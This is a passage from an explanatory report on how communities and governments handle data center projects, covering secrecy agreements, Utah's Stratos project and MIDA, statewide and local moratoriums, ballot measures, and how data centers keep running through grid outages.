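The tax break usually comes from the state. Virginia lets data center companies buy servers and other equipment without paying sales tax, which saved them about $928 million in fiscal year 2023, according to a JLARC estimate reported by Mountain Media News. *Virginia pushes back on data centers* (Sowers, 2026) reports that Loudoun County, which has many of the state's data centers, expects $1.3 billion in tax revenue from them this year. Opponents say the exemptions cost far more than the property taxes bring in. If they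 are right, Loudoun can still gain while taxpayers elsewhere in Virginia bear most of the cost, so its officials have a reason to approve projects that leave the state worse off. The American Economic Liberties Project (2025), a critic of such subsidies, notes that Indiana's program can pay benefits for 50 years.

### Secrecy agreements and shell companies

Developers often ask officials to sign an NDA before they will describe a project. The sociologist Eric Bonds and his student Viktor Newby sent records requests to every Virginia locality with an existing or proposed data center. According to the University of Mary Washington's *Bonds and UMW Student Share Research and Perspective for Virginia Mercury*, 25 of 31 localities had at least one NDA with a data center company. News reports have wrongly described these figures as counts of projects or officials.

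Most of these local governments have signed NDAs, but that doesn't tell us how many projects they kept secret, because a single agreement puts a county on the list. In an earlier stage of the research, the city of Fredericksburg provided only one NDA, a 2018 agreement with Amazon for a project that apparently never happened. Uphaus adds in *Local Jurisdictions Have Signed Non-Disclosure Agreements with Data Center Companies* that Amazon may have wanted some of its agreements for distribution centers rather than data centers.

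The confidentiality agreements are broad, often covering a project's size and its demand for energy and water. Culpeper County signed one with a party it would identify only as "The Company". Amazon's version covers anything that "reasonably should be considered as confidential". An official who signs this can't easily tell what she is still allowed to discuss, so the safest course is not to discuss the project at all.

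In Beaver Dam, Wisconsin, a city of 16,000, a data center project was well advanced before residents heard about it. In December 2023, the city's development corporation signed an NDA with a shell company called Balloonist LLC, promising not to reveal even that a project existed. The following July, the city council voted 12–0 for a preliminary agreement with another shell company, Degas LLC. In November, it created a special tax district to help fund the development. The agendas and minutes for the two meetings didn't mention a data center. The corporation announced a "potential data center project" in February 2025, 14 months after signing the NDA, without naming the company. In December 2025, Meta confirmed that the $1 billion complex was its own.

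Wisconsin Watch's *At least 4 Wisconsin communities signed secrecy deals for billion-dollar data centers* reconstructs this history and finds NDAs in four of the state's seven biggest projects. Trent Campbell, who runs the development corporation, told the outlet that for months after the signing nobody knew whether the project would go ahead. That is a fair reason to say nothing in December 2023 but a poor one in November 2024, when the council was setting up a tax district.

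Balloonist also signed an NDA with Menomonie, in the northwest of the state. Two months later, the city council voted unanimously to define "warehousing" in its land-use rules to include data centers. Residents didn't learn of the $1.6 billion data center proposal until July 2025, more than a year after the vote. The mayor put the project on hold that September, and the council has since reversed the change.

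Banning NDAs would not be enough to prevent this. The village of DeForest, near Madison, had no NDA, but its staff spent seven months planning with the developer QTS before announcing the project. In one email, the village planner admitted it would be hard to seek approvals without disclosing any details.

*Data center developers are pushing Pa. government officials to sign secrecy agreements* (Huangpu, 2026) reports that public records requests in Pennsylvania turned up at least eight NDAs, including one between Amazon and a member of the governor's cabinet. Craig High, a supervisor in rural Anthony Township, refused to sign one with Talen Energy, so the meeting never happened, and he found out only months later that Talen wanted to build a data center. County officials have since voted repeatedly against rezoning the land.

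Larry Padora, a county commissioner elsewhere in the state, did sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), although his county's lawyer had said it would be pointless because Pennsylvania's open-records law would override it. Padora says the NDA didn't change how he dealt with constituents, but he kept Amazon's name to himself until after the announcement, apparently because he had signed it.

### The case for keeping a land deal quiet

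Companies have a good reason to hide their identity while buying land. Neila Wilson, who manages data centers for Visa, told an industry conference that the price rises sharply as soon as the seller knows who is buying. Disney had the same worry in the 1960s and bought its land near Orlando through companies with unrelated names. The savings come from landowners, who sell for less than they could have gotten, so the community as a whole doesn't benefit. But nobody expects a buyer to announce the most it would pay, and a company may also not want competitors to learn where it plans to expand.

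Securities law is a less obvious reason for nondisclosure agreements (NDAs). Wes Cummins, who heads the data center developer Applied Digital, told NPR that an unannounced campus is inside information because his company's shares trade publicly. An NDA serves as a warning to local officials who don't know the rules on insider trading. Susan Bourgeois, Louisiana's economic development secretary, argues that officials are better informed under NDAs because companies tell them more.

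These reasons apply mainly until the company has secured its site and announced the project. Applied Digital's $3.6 billion campus near Boyce, Louisiana, was well past that point in June 2026, when residents came to a town hall meeting with questions about water and power. Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) reports that officials and the company cited an environmental study that had found negligible effects, then admitted that they would not release it. Land prices and insider trading rules can hardly explain that refusal. Another Louisiana parish, West Feliciana, attracted a $10 billion data center without any NDAs. It posted the agreements, including those about water and power, on its website, so residents know what their parish agreed to, though they still have concerns about the project.

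In March 2026, Microsoft became the first big technology company to announce that it would stop using NDAs with local governments. Bisnow's *Tech Giants Have Long Kept Data Center Deals Secret* reports that Google, Amazon and Meta later declined to make the same promise at a hearing in Ohio. Microsoft's decision may have less effect than it seems to, because independent developers who build for the technology companies often have NDAs with their future tenants. A council could then tell residents everything it knows and still not know who would use the computers. In Limerick Township, Pennsylvania, a developer's lawyer told supervisors he was "not at liberty to disclose" the possible users of a 1.4-million-square-foot data center.

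Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, banned NDAs on data center projects in August 2026, but only for the agencies he oversees. Pima County, Arizona, chose a compromise that fits the arguments for secrecy better than a complete ban. Its NDAs expire 90 days before any public body votes, and officials then have to disclose all the details, according to the AI Now Institute. Under the same rule, officials in Beaver Dam would have had to disclose the project around April 2024, ten months before residents heard about it.

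### Utah's Stratos project

An NDA delays when residents learn about a proposed data center, but their local council normally still decides whether it gets built. In Utah, however, a state authority has taken over much of a county's power to decide on a project that could become one of the world's largest data centers.

O'Leary Digital, which the television investor Kevin O'Leary co-founded, wants to build the Stratos project in the Hansel Valley, an undeveloped part of Box Elder County north of the Great Salt Lake. The project area covers 40,000 acres, almost three times the size of Manhattan, though most of the land would stay open. The campus would generate its own electricity, at first from natural gas. KSL's *Box Elder County data center plans quietly edging ahead* gives 1.5 GW for the first phase and up to 9 GW in the long run, more than twice what all of Utah now uses on average. In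 July 2026, The Salt Lake Tribune's *Designing the Box Elder County data center is 'full steam ahead'* described a reduced plan, with about 10,000 acres for the campus and roughly as much open land around it.

The state body in charge is the Military Installation Development Authority (MIDA). Utah's legislature created it in 2007 to develop underused military land and protect defense jobs, and later let it oversee large economic projects more generally. Inside its project areas, MIDA can issue bonds, levy taxes and decide how land is used. Senator Jerry Stevenson, a member of its board, explained to fellow lawmakers in 2024 that MIDA had all the powers of a city. But voters don't elect the board, as they would a city council. The governor appoints five of the seven voting members, and the leaders of the state Senate and House appoint one each (Knox and Cabrera, 2026, *5 things to know about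 MIDA*).

O'Leary was talking to Governor Spencer Cox by January 8, 2026, and the governor's economic development office referred the project to MIDA that month. The three county commissioners heard only rumors until about the end of March, when a landowner called to tell them about the deal. Commissioner Lee Perry gave this account in the KUER interview *Box Elder's commissioners felt their hands were tied on the data center*. The plans became public that spring.

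On April 24, the board of the Military Installation Development Authority (MIDA) spent about an hour on Stratos and took five unanimous votes, which are listed in the draft minutes, *MIDA Loan Approval Committee Meeting* (2026). The board adopted a plan for the area and a land-use code to govern it. It also approved an agreement with the county and another that gives the developer vested rights, meaning that later rule changes generally can't be applied to it. The board could have set the energy tax as high as 6 percent but chose 0.5 percent to compete with other states.

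Utah law requires the county's consent when a MIDA project includes private land. The commissioners consented on May 4 while a crowd at the county fairgrounds booed them. This was ten days after MIDA's vote and about five weeks after the landowner's phone call.

The state has some strong arguments for the project. According to the Utah Governor's Office's *Frequently Asked Questions Stratos Project Area*, the under secretary of the Air Force had asked MIDA to find places for independent power and computing that would support defense. The land is remote, ranchers use most of it for seasonal grazing, and all the owners agreed to take part. The county would get about $30 million a year at first and $108 million a year at full size, or roughly $1,800 for each of its approximately 60,000 residents. The developer also projects 2,000 permanent jobs, though at 9 GW that would be about 0.2 jobs per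 megawatt, near the bottom of the range for hyperscale campuses. The votes in April and May did not authorize construction, because the project still needs state air and water permits, which residents can comment on.

Opponents fear that the project would pollute the air and take water from a region where the Great Salt Lake is already drying up. They also complain that officials rushed the decision without enough study, as KSL's *Box Elder County data center foes sue to reverse decision* reports. The water figures support the complaint about haste, since the commissioners agreed to the project while its engineers were still working out what it would consume. The governor's office told residents that the campus would need about as much water as a large office complex. By October, the developer was promising to use less than 900,000 gallons a day at full size. Even if each of the 2,000 workers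 used 50 gallons a day, a lot for an office, they would need only 100,000.

The permit process has also become harder for opponents to use. They filed nearly 4,000 formal protests against the first water rights application, but the developer withdrew that application two days after the county's vote, and protests don't carry over to a new one. UPR's *How Utah policy changes cleared a path for Stratos data center project* describes a state law from earlier in 2026 that critics say narrows what the official in charge of water rights may consider.

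### Could the county have refused?

Perry says he couldn't have stopped the project. The county had never zoned the land, so the developer could have taken its plans straight to the county's building official, who would have had 21 days to decide and could have rejected them only on safety grounds. By working with MIDA, the county got more tax revenue, fire trucks and a role in reviewing the plans. MIDA's executive director chairs the review committee, but the county recommends most of its other members.

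Perry's reasoning is plausible, but the county may have had other choices. In June it imposed a 180-day moratorium on data centers that exempted Stratos. On December 2 it zoned its remaining open land and banned data centers that need 10 MW or more from unincorporated areas, according to KSL's *After Stratos controversy, Box Elder County leaders ban big data centers*. If the commissioners had taken either step in April, they might have blocked the route that worried Perry. The developer could have sued, and the legislature could have overruled the county. But O'Leary told MIDA's board that Utah's leadership and speed had made the project possible. If he meant it, the county's consent was worth a lot to him, and the commissioners had more bargaining power than Perry thought.

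Officials at both levels have since described the decision as someone else's. Cox said he doesn't control MIDA, although he appoints most of its voting members. Perry said the county had turned the project over to MIDA, so MIDA would have to answer questions about the project's future.

Opponents applied for a referendum on the county's consent, but County Attorney Stephen Hadfield rejected their applications in late May. Utah voters can challenge new laws by referendum but not administrative decisions, and Hadfield considered the commissioners' votes administrative because they applied existing law to one project. The county also maintains that its consent is irrevocable. The referendum's sponsors reply that the commissioners were free to say no and that their choice permanently changed who governs a large part of the county, as Cabrera (2026) reports in *Box Elder County residents won't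 get to vote on data center referendum*. To a layperson, that looks much more like making policy than carrying it out, but the legal question is narrower. Opponents in Maryland lost on similar grounds in June, when a judge ruled that Frederick County's voters couldn't hold a referendum on a data center zone because the ordinance creating it did not count as a law under the county's charter (Berg, 2026, *Md. Voters Can't Weigh In On Data Center Zone, Judge Rules*).

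The Utah group appealed to a state court in June, and O'Leary Digital joined the case on the county's side. *O'Leary, Box Elder County ask for dismissal of lawsuit over citizen referendum* (Winslow, 2026) reported in August that both wanted the judge to dismiss the case. *A fight over one word could help decide whether Box Elder voters* (Banta, 2026) reported that the appeal was still pending in mid-September, and the question did not make the November ballot. KSL counted three unresolved lawsuits over the project on October 1. Meanwhile, O'Leary Digital has continued its engineering work.

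Perry and another commissioner lost their primaries in June, as did the state Senate president, who chaired MIDA's board. But the approvals survived, and the county's new ban doesn't apply to Stratos. One premise of the argument about buildings is that long-lived construction makes decisions hard to reverse. In Box Elder County, agreements have made the decision hard to reverse before construction has begun, though a court could still undo them.

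### When higher governments override local ones

Utah at least required the county's consent. West Virginia no longer does for data centers that the state certifies as "high impact", which House Bill 2014 exempted in 2025 from county and city rules on zoning, noise and lighting. The host county gets only 30 percent of the property tax from these projects. A state can do this because American counties and cities have only the powers that their state gives them. Perry complained to KUER that state officials treat counties as "subsidiaries", which is close to their legal status.

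The federal government has less direct control over what people build on private land. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order to speed up federal permits for large data centers, including those that would add more than 100 MW of demand. The order also directs federal departments to make land available, but it does not override local zoning rules. A December 2025 order calls for Congress to override many state laws on AI. The proposed override would not cover state rules on data center infrastructure, apart from general changes to permitting.

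A developer can get around a city's opposition by building on federal land, where local zoning generally doesn't apply. In Nevada, Townsite Solar 2 applied to build a data center on land belonging to Boulder City. After dozens of residents objected, the company withdrew its application and moved the project to a federal parcel outside the city. The Bureau of Land Management, which manages the parcel, approved the data center as a change to a solar farm it had permitted in 2023.

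The city council then voted unanimously to appeal, States Newsroom reports. An administrative judge at the Interior Department paused construction during the case, which could take years. The Nevada Independent's *Judge orders pause on Boulder City data center* quotes his finding that a solar farm and a data center are not "substantially the same". Boulder City had lost its zoning power over the project, but it could still insist that the federal government follow its own rules.

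In England, the national minister responsible for planning can decide individual cases by taking over an application before the local council decides, or an appeal after the council refuses. In 2024 the new Labour government took over appeals for data centers in Hertfordshire and Buckinghamshire that local councils had rejected, and it later approved them. Campaigners challenged the approval of one of the Buckinghamshire projects, at Iver, and in early 2026 the government conceded that it had made a legal error over the environmental effects. Ministers can also use this power to refuse projects, as the Conservative minister Michael Gove did in 2023 with an earlier, larger version of the Iver project.

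Since January 2026, developers in England have also been able to ask to use the planning system normally used for nationally significant infrastructure, such as big power stations. If the minister agrees, the application goes to the national government from the start, and the local council can only give its views. Responsibility is clearer than under MIDA, because a named minister who answers to Parliament signs the decision, but local people have even less formal power than Box Elder County had.

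### Is computing a special case?

None of these methods is new. Boondoggle's *The Secret Cost of Data Centers* points out that secrecy agreements are common in economic development deals of all kinds. Two years after Disney finished secretly buying land in Florida, the legislature gave the company's new district its own power over zoning and building codes. Stadium authorities with appointed boards have spent public money for decades. Interstate gas pipelines go further than any data center in Utah, because a federal permit lets the pipeline company take land from owners who refuse to sell, while the owners of the Stratos land all agreed to its inclusion.

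MIDA has used its powers for a ski resort. It wanted to build a hotel on open space in Park City, but the city acted to preserve the land, so MIDA moved the project to neighboring Wasatch County. The resulting 381-room Grand Hyatt has 100 rooms available to service members at special rates. That military purpose was thin, but it can be measured. The governor's office gives no comparable figure for how much of Stratos's computing would serve the military.

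The scale of the electricity demand does set data centers apart. Bonds accepts that NDAs are common in economic development but says they matter much more for a project that could use as much energy as a county than for a warehouse. Data centers can also be built in more places than a highway or a pipeline, so developers can make counties compete for them, and officials who want the tax revenue have a reason to accept secrecy and move fast. Carmakers also do this when choosing a factory site, but a car factory brings thousands of permanent jobs and a workforce that lives nearby.

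A council voting on a data center also knows less about how it will be used than a council voting on a highway, which will carry cars. The council may know the data center's height, noise level and water use, but the owner can change what the computers do at any time without another permit. Zoning was designed to control effects on the neighbors, and it gives the council no practical say over what the computers do.

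## Have communities been able to stop or change data center projects?

Communities in the United States have stopped dozens of data center projects since 2024, and by October 2026 hundreds of local governments had paused or banned new ones. This is strong evidence that local control is not simply disappearing. But companies are building more data centers than ever, so some refusals may only have delayed or moved projects.

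### New York's pause

On July 14, 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the country's first statewide moratorium on large data centers. In May, she had told reporters that she was not considering a "flat-out moratorium." Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause*, reports that the scale of the 30 applications then pending helped change her mind, and that she made the pause a centerpiece of her reelection campaign.

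Hochul's Executive Order 62 applies to data centers that "consume or can consume" at least 50 MW, as quoted in Linklaters' *New York Becomes First U.S. State to Impose a Statewide Data Center*, so a developer can't avoid the order by promising to run a 200 MW site at 40 MW. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*, the state's environmental department must stop reviewing incomplete permit applications while another department studies the industry's effects. Developers who had already completed their applications can therefore continue. The order also exempts some facilities, including those used mainly for manufacturing, medical care or education, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026).

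The governor's office says the pause will last up to one year, but Jones Day's *New York Enacts First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) points out that the order sets no such limit. The pause runs until the study is finished, which could take more than a year.

The order was still in force in early December. Legislators had passed a stricter bill before Hochul signed the order, and the bill was on its way to her desk on December 2, according to Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (2026). It would impose a one-year pause on permits for data centers above 20 MW, and Bloomberg Government's *New York Lawmakers on Track to Halt Data Center Construction* (2026) reported that she had until December to act on it.

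The lower threshold would make little difference to the biggest projects. New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* reports 28 large data centers waiting for grid connections, with a combined demand of 9,682 MW, or an average of about 346 MW each. A more important difference is that a governor can withdraw her own order at any time, while only the legislature can repeal a law.

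Other states have been more cautious. Maine's legislature voted to pause data center construction until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill, as MultiState reports. South Dakota considered a statewide pause but instead gave local governments the power to ban or regulate data centers. Pennsylvania now requires local consent before the state issues its permits, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026). The South Dakota and Pennsylvania laws make it easier for communities to refuse data centers, while West Virginia exempted some from local zoning.

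### How a local moratorium works

A moratorium is usually an ordinance in which a city council or county board tells its staff not to accept or approve certain applications for a fixed period. Officials use that time to write permanent rules on matters such as noise, water use and distance from homes. They may hire consultants, hold hearings and ask the utility how much power it can supply. *25 Questions for States and Cities to Ask During a Moratorium* (Balu, 2026) is a checklist for them. Without a pause, a developer could file under the old rules while officials were still drafting the new ones.

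A moratorium is easier to defend in court if it is short and has a clear purpose. In a 2002 case about land around Lake Tahoe, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month building pause did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation. The majority added that courts might be more skeptical of pauses longer than a year. By that reasoning, the six-month pause in Harpersville, Alabama, is fairly safe, while Independence County, Arkansas, took a bigger risk with a moratorium that lasts through 2031.

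*Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) lists Harpersville and Superior, Wisconsin, among the governments that acted before any developer applied. Harpersville acted after developers had approached its neighbors. Superior adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data center across the state line in Hermantown, Minnesota. By acting early, such governments avoid what happened in Beaver Dam, where residents learned about a project only after the council had agreed to its terms.

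Counts of local restrictions vary widely. In the spring of 2026, Tom's Hardware's *AI data center bans are rapidly multiplying across the US* reported 69 jurisdictions, using a tracker that separates active, permanent, proposed and expired bans. By the end of June, *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026) reported more than 300 bans and moratoriums since 2023, most of them from 2026. In August, McGuireWoods reported that more than 100 local governments had bans or restrictions, while Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* cited the news site Heatmap's count of over 530 local laws.

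The definitions explain part of the difference. Heatmap counted laws that restrict data centers as well as laws that ban them, and one town can pass several. A running total since 2023 also includes pauses that have ended. ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) gives the most useful recent figure, which counts places instead of laws. The United States has about 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships, so about 1.3 percent of them have paused data centers. Many of the rest lack suitable land or power, but developers still have plenty of other places to try.

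Most of the local measures are pauses to write rules, according to Aton's *Coming to a county near you* (2026). A moratorium is therefore best judged by what the council adopts when it ends. The National League of Cities' tracker listed at least 28 cities and counties with data center ordinances by August, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). That count is probably incomplete, and many of the pauses had just begun.

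### Counting the projects

Most published figures on stopped projects come from Data Center Watch, which belongs to 10a Labs, an AI security consultancy. It follows individual projects and records those that local opposition has blocked or delayed. Its first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, covered about two years. Exponent (2025) divides the total into $18 billion of projects blocked and $46 billion delayed. Later totals appear in Fortune (2026), Fortune's *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (2026), Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

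| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Estimated value | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to March 2025 | no figure | $64 billion | Data Center Watch |
| April to June 2025 | 20 | $98 billion | Fortune |
| All of 2025 | at least 48 | $156 billion | Fortune |
| January to March 2026 | at least 75 | about $130 billion | Data Center Watch |
| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | TechSpot |

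The average value of an affected project fell from $4.9 billion in the spring of 2025 to $1.5 billion a year later. Opponents may be challenging more small projects, or the researchers may be getting better at finding the smaller ones.

The totals are hard to interpret because they combine blocked and delayed projects, so a project that opens six months late counts as much as one that never opens. In the first report, only 28 percent of the money was in blocked projects. Cancellations are a stricter measure. Fortune reports that they rose from six in 2024 to 25 in 2025, with more than 20 in the first quarter of 2026. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that they doubled in the third quarter, when an estimated $64 billion in planned investment came to a halt.

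It is also hard to know how many of these projects would have gone ahead without opposition. In February 2026, the research firm Sightline Climate predicted that 30 to 50 percent of the data centers due to open that year would be late or might never open. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) lists power constraints, equipment shortages and opposition among the reasons. A company that can't get transformers might prefer to blame its delay on local opponents, who would have an incentive to claim credit for it.

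10a Labs sells its detailed reports to people who worry about political risk, and alarming totals help sales. Its researchers also look for conflict, so they will probably miss projects that cause none. According to TechSpot, the projects disrupted in the second quarter of 2026 made up more than half of the large ones the group began tracking in that period. This doesn't mean that opponents disrupted half of all large projects in the country. The trend is more believable than any single total, since cancellations have risen too.

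Even so, Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reports record construction in the main American markets in the first half of 2026, with only 1.4 percent of existing capacity vacant. $68 billion of disrupted projects would be a little over 2 GW at Epoch AI's estimate of about $30 billion per gigawatt. Losing that much in a quarter would hurt the industry, but companies are still expanding.

### What voters think

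In a Gallup survey published in May 2026, 71 percent of Americans opposed having an AI data center built near their home, including 48 percent who were strongly opposed, as Webull reports. A September 2025 poll found that 44 percent would welcome a data center nearby, according to Fortune (2025). Opinion may well have hardened in between, but the two results don't measure the change because the polls asked different questions.

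On November 3, 2026, voters decided 41 local measures on data centers, according to a count by the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia cited in *Janesville Passes Referendum Limiting Data Centers, Part of National Wave* (Schulz, 2026). The industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Voters everywhere else banned construction or halted all planned facilities, according to Mother Jones, as quoted in *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* (Miller, 2026).

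Several of the ballot measures on data centers were only advisory. In Joliet, Illinois, nearly 80 percent of voters opposed letting the city council approve AI data centers, but the council doesn't have to follow the result. The vote also came late, because Joliet had already made a comprehensive development agreement for a data center by August. Four townships near St. Louis also held votes, and at least 74 percent of voters in each opposed data centers.

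Voters in Janesville, Wisconsin, adopted a binding rule that requires their approval for any project worth more than $450 million on the site of the city's old General Motors plant. The measure passed with 62.82 percent of the vote, but the data center proposal that prompted it had already failed. In April, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, had approved a rule requiring a referendum on large tax-funded development districts, by 2,710 votes to 1,371. Oracle's $15 billion campus there is still under construction, however.

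Residents of Monterey Park, California, voted by 10,321 to 1,362 to ban data centers throughout the city. Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure* notes that only another public vote can lift the ban. So a future city council can't reverse it in exchange for a generous offer from a developer.

These results don't show how the whole country would vote. Most places never hold such a vote, and those that do often have an active campaign against a project. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) also includes only questions specifically about data centers or written to stop one. Still, activists' votes alone can't explain margins of three or four to one.

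Getting a question onto the ballot can be the hardest part. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* reports that the town clerk in Marana, Arizona, rejected a petition with about 2,800 signatures because the forms lacked legal descriptions of the land. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that voters couldn't hold a referendum on a data center's tax incentives. Opponents in Joplin, Missouri, collected only about 2,800 of the 5,000 signatures they needed.

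Voters can also remove local officials. Collins (2026), in *As data center worries grow, here is every US state*, reports that a St. Louis suburb voted out half its council over a data center. Nationally, the effect is less clear. A poll quoted by Miller found that more than half of midterm voters considered AI and data centers a major or crucial factor in their vote, but that figure doesn't separate the two. In September, Data Center Watch found only limited evidence that a candidate's position on data centers consistently decides elections.

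### How developers respond

Developers often respond to a refusal by suing. Hill County, Texas, imposed a one-year ban on data centers in its rural areas, then rescinded it after a developer sued, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed*. The county's position was weak because Texas counties have little power over land use.

Saline Township, Michigan, used its zoning power in September 2025, when its board refused to rezone farmland for a data center. The developer, Related Digital, sued. The township settled the next month and let the project go ahead in return for conditions that included money for fire departments and farmland preservation. Fortune puts the project at $16 billion and treats the case as an example of companies steamrolling a community. The township did win concessions, but a small government that can't afford a long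 lawsuit may have to settle even if it has a good case.

Other developers change the design. In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of a data center called Project Blue, which would have given it city water. The developer, Beale Infrastructure, continued the project on the same site, but the vote led it to switch to a cooling system that needs far less water. Water use was probably the project's most unpopular feature. In Utah, the developer of Stratos also reduced its plans after a public outcry.

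A developer can also look for a more welcoming government. After residents of Boulder City refused one company, it moved its project to federal land nearby.

### Agreements with the neighbors

Some communities bargain instead of refusing. In a community benefit agreement, a developer promises things like money for schools, local hiring or limits on noise in return for support or approval. By August 2026, Route Fifty reported, four cities had comprehensive development agreements for data centers: Festus and St. Louis in Missouri, Joliet in Illinois and Memphis in Tennessee. St. Louis negotiated about $15 million in benefits, which is the cost of half a megawatt of data center at $30 billion per gigawatt.

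The value of such an agreement depends on how long the promises last and who can enforce them. A one-time payment may be spent within a few years, but neighbors will hear the cooling fans for decades. If only the city signs the contract, residents usually can't sue when the developer breaks it, and the city may not want to sue its largest taxpayer. Neighborhood groups that sign an agreement can get their own right to sue, though they would have to pay for a lawyer. The Saline Township settlement is stronger in one respect because it is a court judgment, which a judge can enforce.

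Most enforcement provisions are still untested, and it is hard to know how well they work until someone uses one to fine a company or stop an expansion. A cautious city could ask for annual payments, a meter the public can read, and automatic penalties. Those terms would also give residents some information that inspectors rarely collect.

### Google in Santiago

Opposition has also changed projects outside the United States. In Chile, Google received an environmental permit in 2020 for a $200 million data center in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago. The original design could have drawn 169 liters of groundwater a second in a region in a long drought. Residents campaigned against the project for years. In February 2024, an environmental court partly reversed the permit because the review hadn't properly considered how climate change would affect the aquifer. That September, Google announced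 that it would restart the permit process with an air-cooled design.

The residents succeeded because Chilean law required an environmental review and a court was willing to examine it closely, not because they had a veto. The process took about four years. They won on water, the issue that the law let the court consider. Air cooling typically needs more electricity than water cooling, so the new design reduces demand on the aquifer but increases demand on the grid.

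### What a refusal costs

Supporters of data centers argue that a town that turns one down loses money it badly needs. The sums can be very large. Loudoun County, for example, expects $1.3 billion in tax revenue from them this year. Commercial Property Executive's *How Significant Is the Backlash Against Data Centers?* quotes a supporter of one project who expected more than 800 construction jobs, 100 permanent jobs and substantial property taxes. Permanent jobs are few for the size of the investment, so the argument is mostly about taxes. A poor town with a closed factory has few other chances to raise that much money.

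Janesville is such a place. Its General Motors site has stood empty for almost two decades and needs $30 million of environmental cleanup. The region's business association told Schulz that the new rule creates uncertainty that "can cause investment to move elsewhere." The rule covers any project above $450 million, so a car factory would need a referendum too. Few housing projects would reach that limit, but Port Washington's $10 million threshold for tax districts could affect a lot more ordinary development.

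If a town refuses a data center and it opens in the next county, that county collects the property tax, so the state as a whole doesn't necessarily lose. The town avoids costs such as new roads and water pipes, and keeps the land for another use. Whether the town is better off depends on the tax break it would have granted and whether another buyer appears. It can't work this out if the developer hasn't disclosed the terms.

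### Do refused projects go elsewhere?

The evidence so far is consistent with residents using democratic control successfully, by stopping the worst projects and improving others. It is also consistent with residents pushing data centers toward places with less money, weaker zoning and fewer people to object. Both could be true, since a city's refusal could lead a developer to approach a poorer county instead.

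The second reading has some support. Developers have moved after refusals, and Hill County shows how little some rural governments can do. Atlanta has also passed Northern Virginia in data center construction, according to Vincent. But companies may have gone there for electricity or land, and Atlanta has plenty of lawyers and journalists.

Other evidence suggests that small places can also resist. Chang describes the restrictions as concentrated in the Midwest and South, and several governments in the September briefing are rural counties or small towns. TechSpot reports that Data Center Watch has identified 843 opposition groups across every state except Hawaii. If opposition is this widespread, a developer who leaves one town will often face it in the next too. This evidence weakens the claim that distance from big cities takes away local control, although it is of little use for judging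 places where residents don't learn of a project in time.

To decide between the readings, a researcher would need to follow the companies after a refusal. Developers usually consider several sites at once, so a new project in another county wouldn't prove that the refused one had moved there. The researcher would have to compare refused companies with similar companies that won approval, to see whether the refused companies built more elsewhere over the next two or three years. If the replacement sites were in communities with lower incomes and fewer planning staff, and the projects faced weaker conditions, opposition would be moving the burden to people less able to refuse it. If companies came back with lower water use and public contracts, and offered poor counties the same terms as rich ones, local control would be effective far beyond the towns that refused projects.

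Nobody seems to have done this study. Researchers could start with the cancellation lists they already keep, but shell companies and secret tenants make it hard to tell whether a new proposal comes from the same customer. Disclosure rules would help researchers answer the question and help the next town decide on a proposal.

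## Who can shut a data center down?

The owner of a data center can stop it within minutes by switching off the servers remotely. Outsiders have to use legal means or try to cut its power. A utility can disconnect a site from the grid in a fraction of a second, but most data centers are built to keep running when that happens.

### From the power line to the server

A hyperscale site usually takes electricity from high-voltage transmission lines. Transformers in a substation lower the voltage, and the current then passes through switchboards and battery units to the racks. Circuit breakers at the substation can disconnect the whole site from the grid.

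When grid power fails, the batteries take over instantly. They typically last a few minutes and rarely more than fifteen, but the diesel generators usually start in less than a minute. Instead of batteries, some sites use a heavy spinning flywheel that stores just enough energy to start a diesel engine. The generators also have to power the cooling.

After that, the limit is fuel. Many operators store enough diesel for one or two days and have contracts for more. A large diesel generator burns roughly 0.07 gallons per kilowatt-hour, so a site with 500 MW of generators running at full power would need

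500,000 kW × 0.07 gallons per kWh = 35,000 gallons per hour

or 840,000 gallons a day. That is about a hundred tanker trucks. A small data center could probably go on like this for weeks, but a giant campus would struggle to get enough deliveries.

Some companies install less backup power in halls that only train AI models, because training can resume from a saved copy. In those halls, cutting grid power stops the computing once the batteries run out.

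### The evening 1,500 MW left the grid

At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrestor, a device that protects power lines from surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia. Automatic equipment tried three times from each end to put the line back into service, but the fault was still there each time, so the voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds. Each dip lasted less than a tenth of a second and took the voltage down to between 25 and 40 percent of normal.

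About 1,500 MW of data center demand disappeared from the grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, investigated. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* found that the data centers' own controls had switched them to backup power and that utility equipment had not disconnected any of the demand.

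Many battery systems return to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. But some of the data centers also had a control that counts voltage dips. Typically, after three dips within a minute, the control switches the site to backup power until someone reconnects it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. At that moment, about 1,260 MW, or 84 percent of the total, disconnected from the grid for hours.

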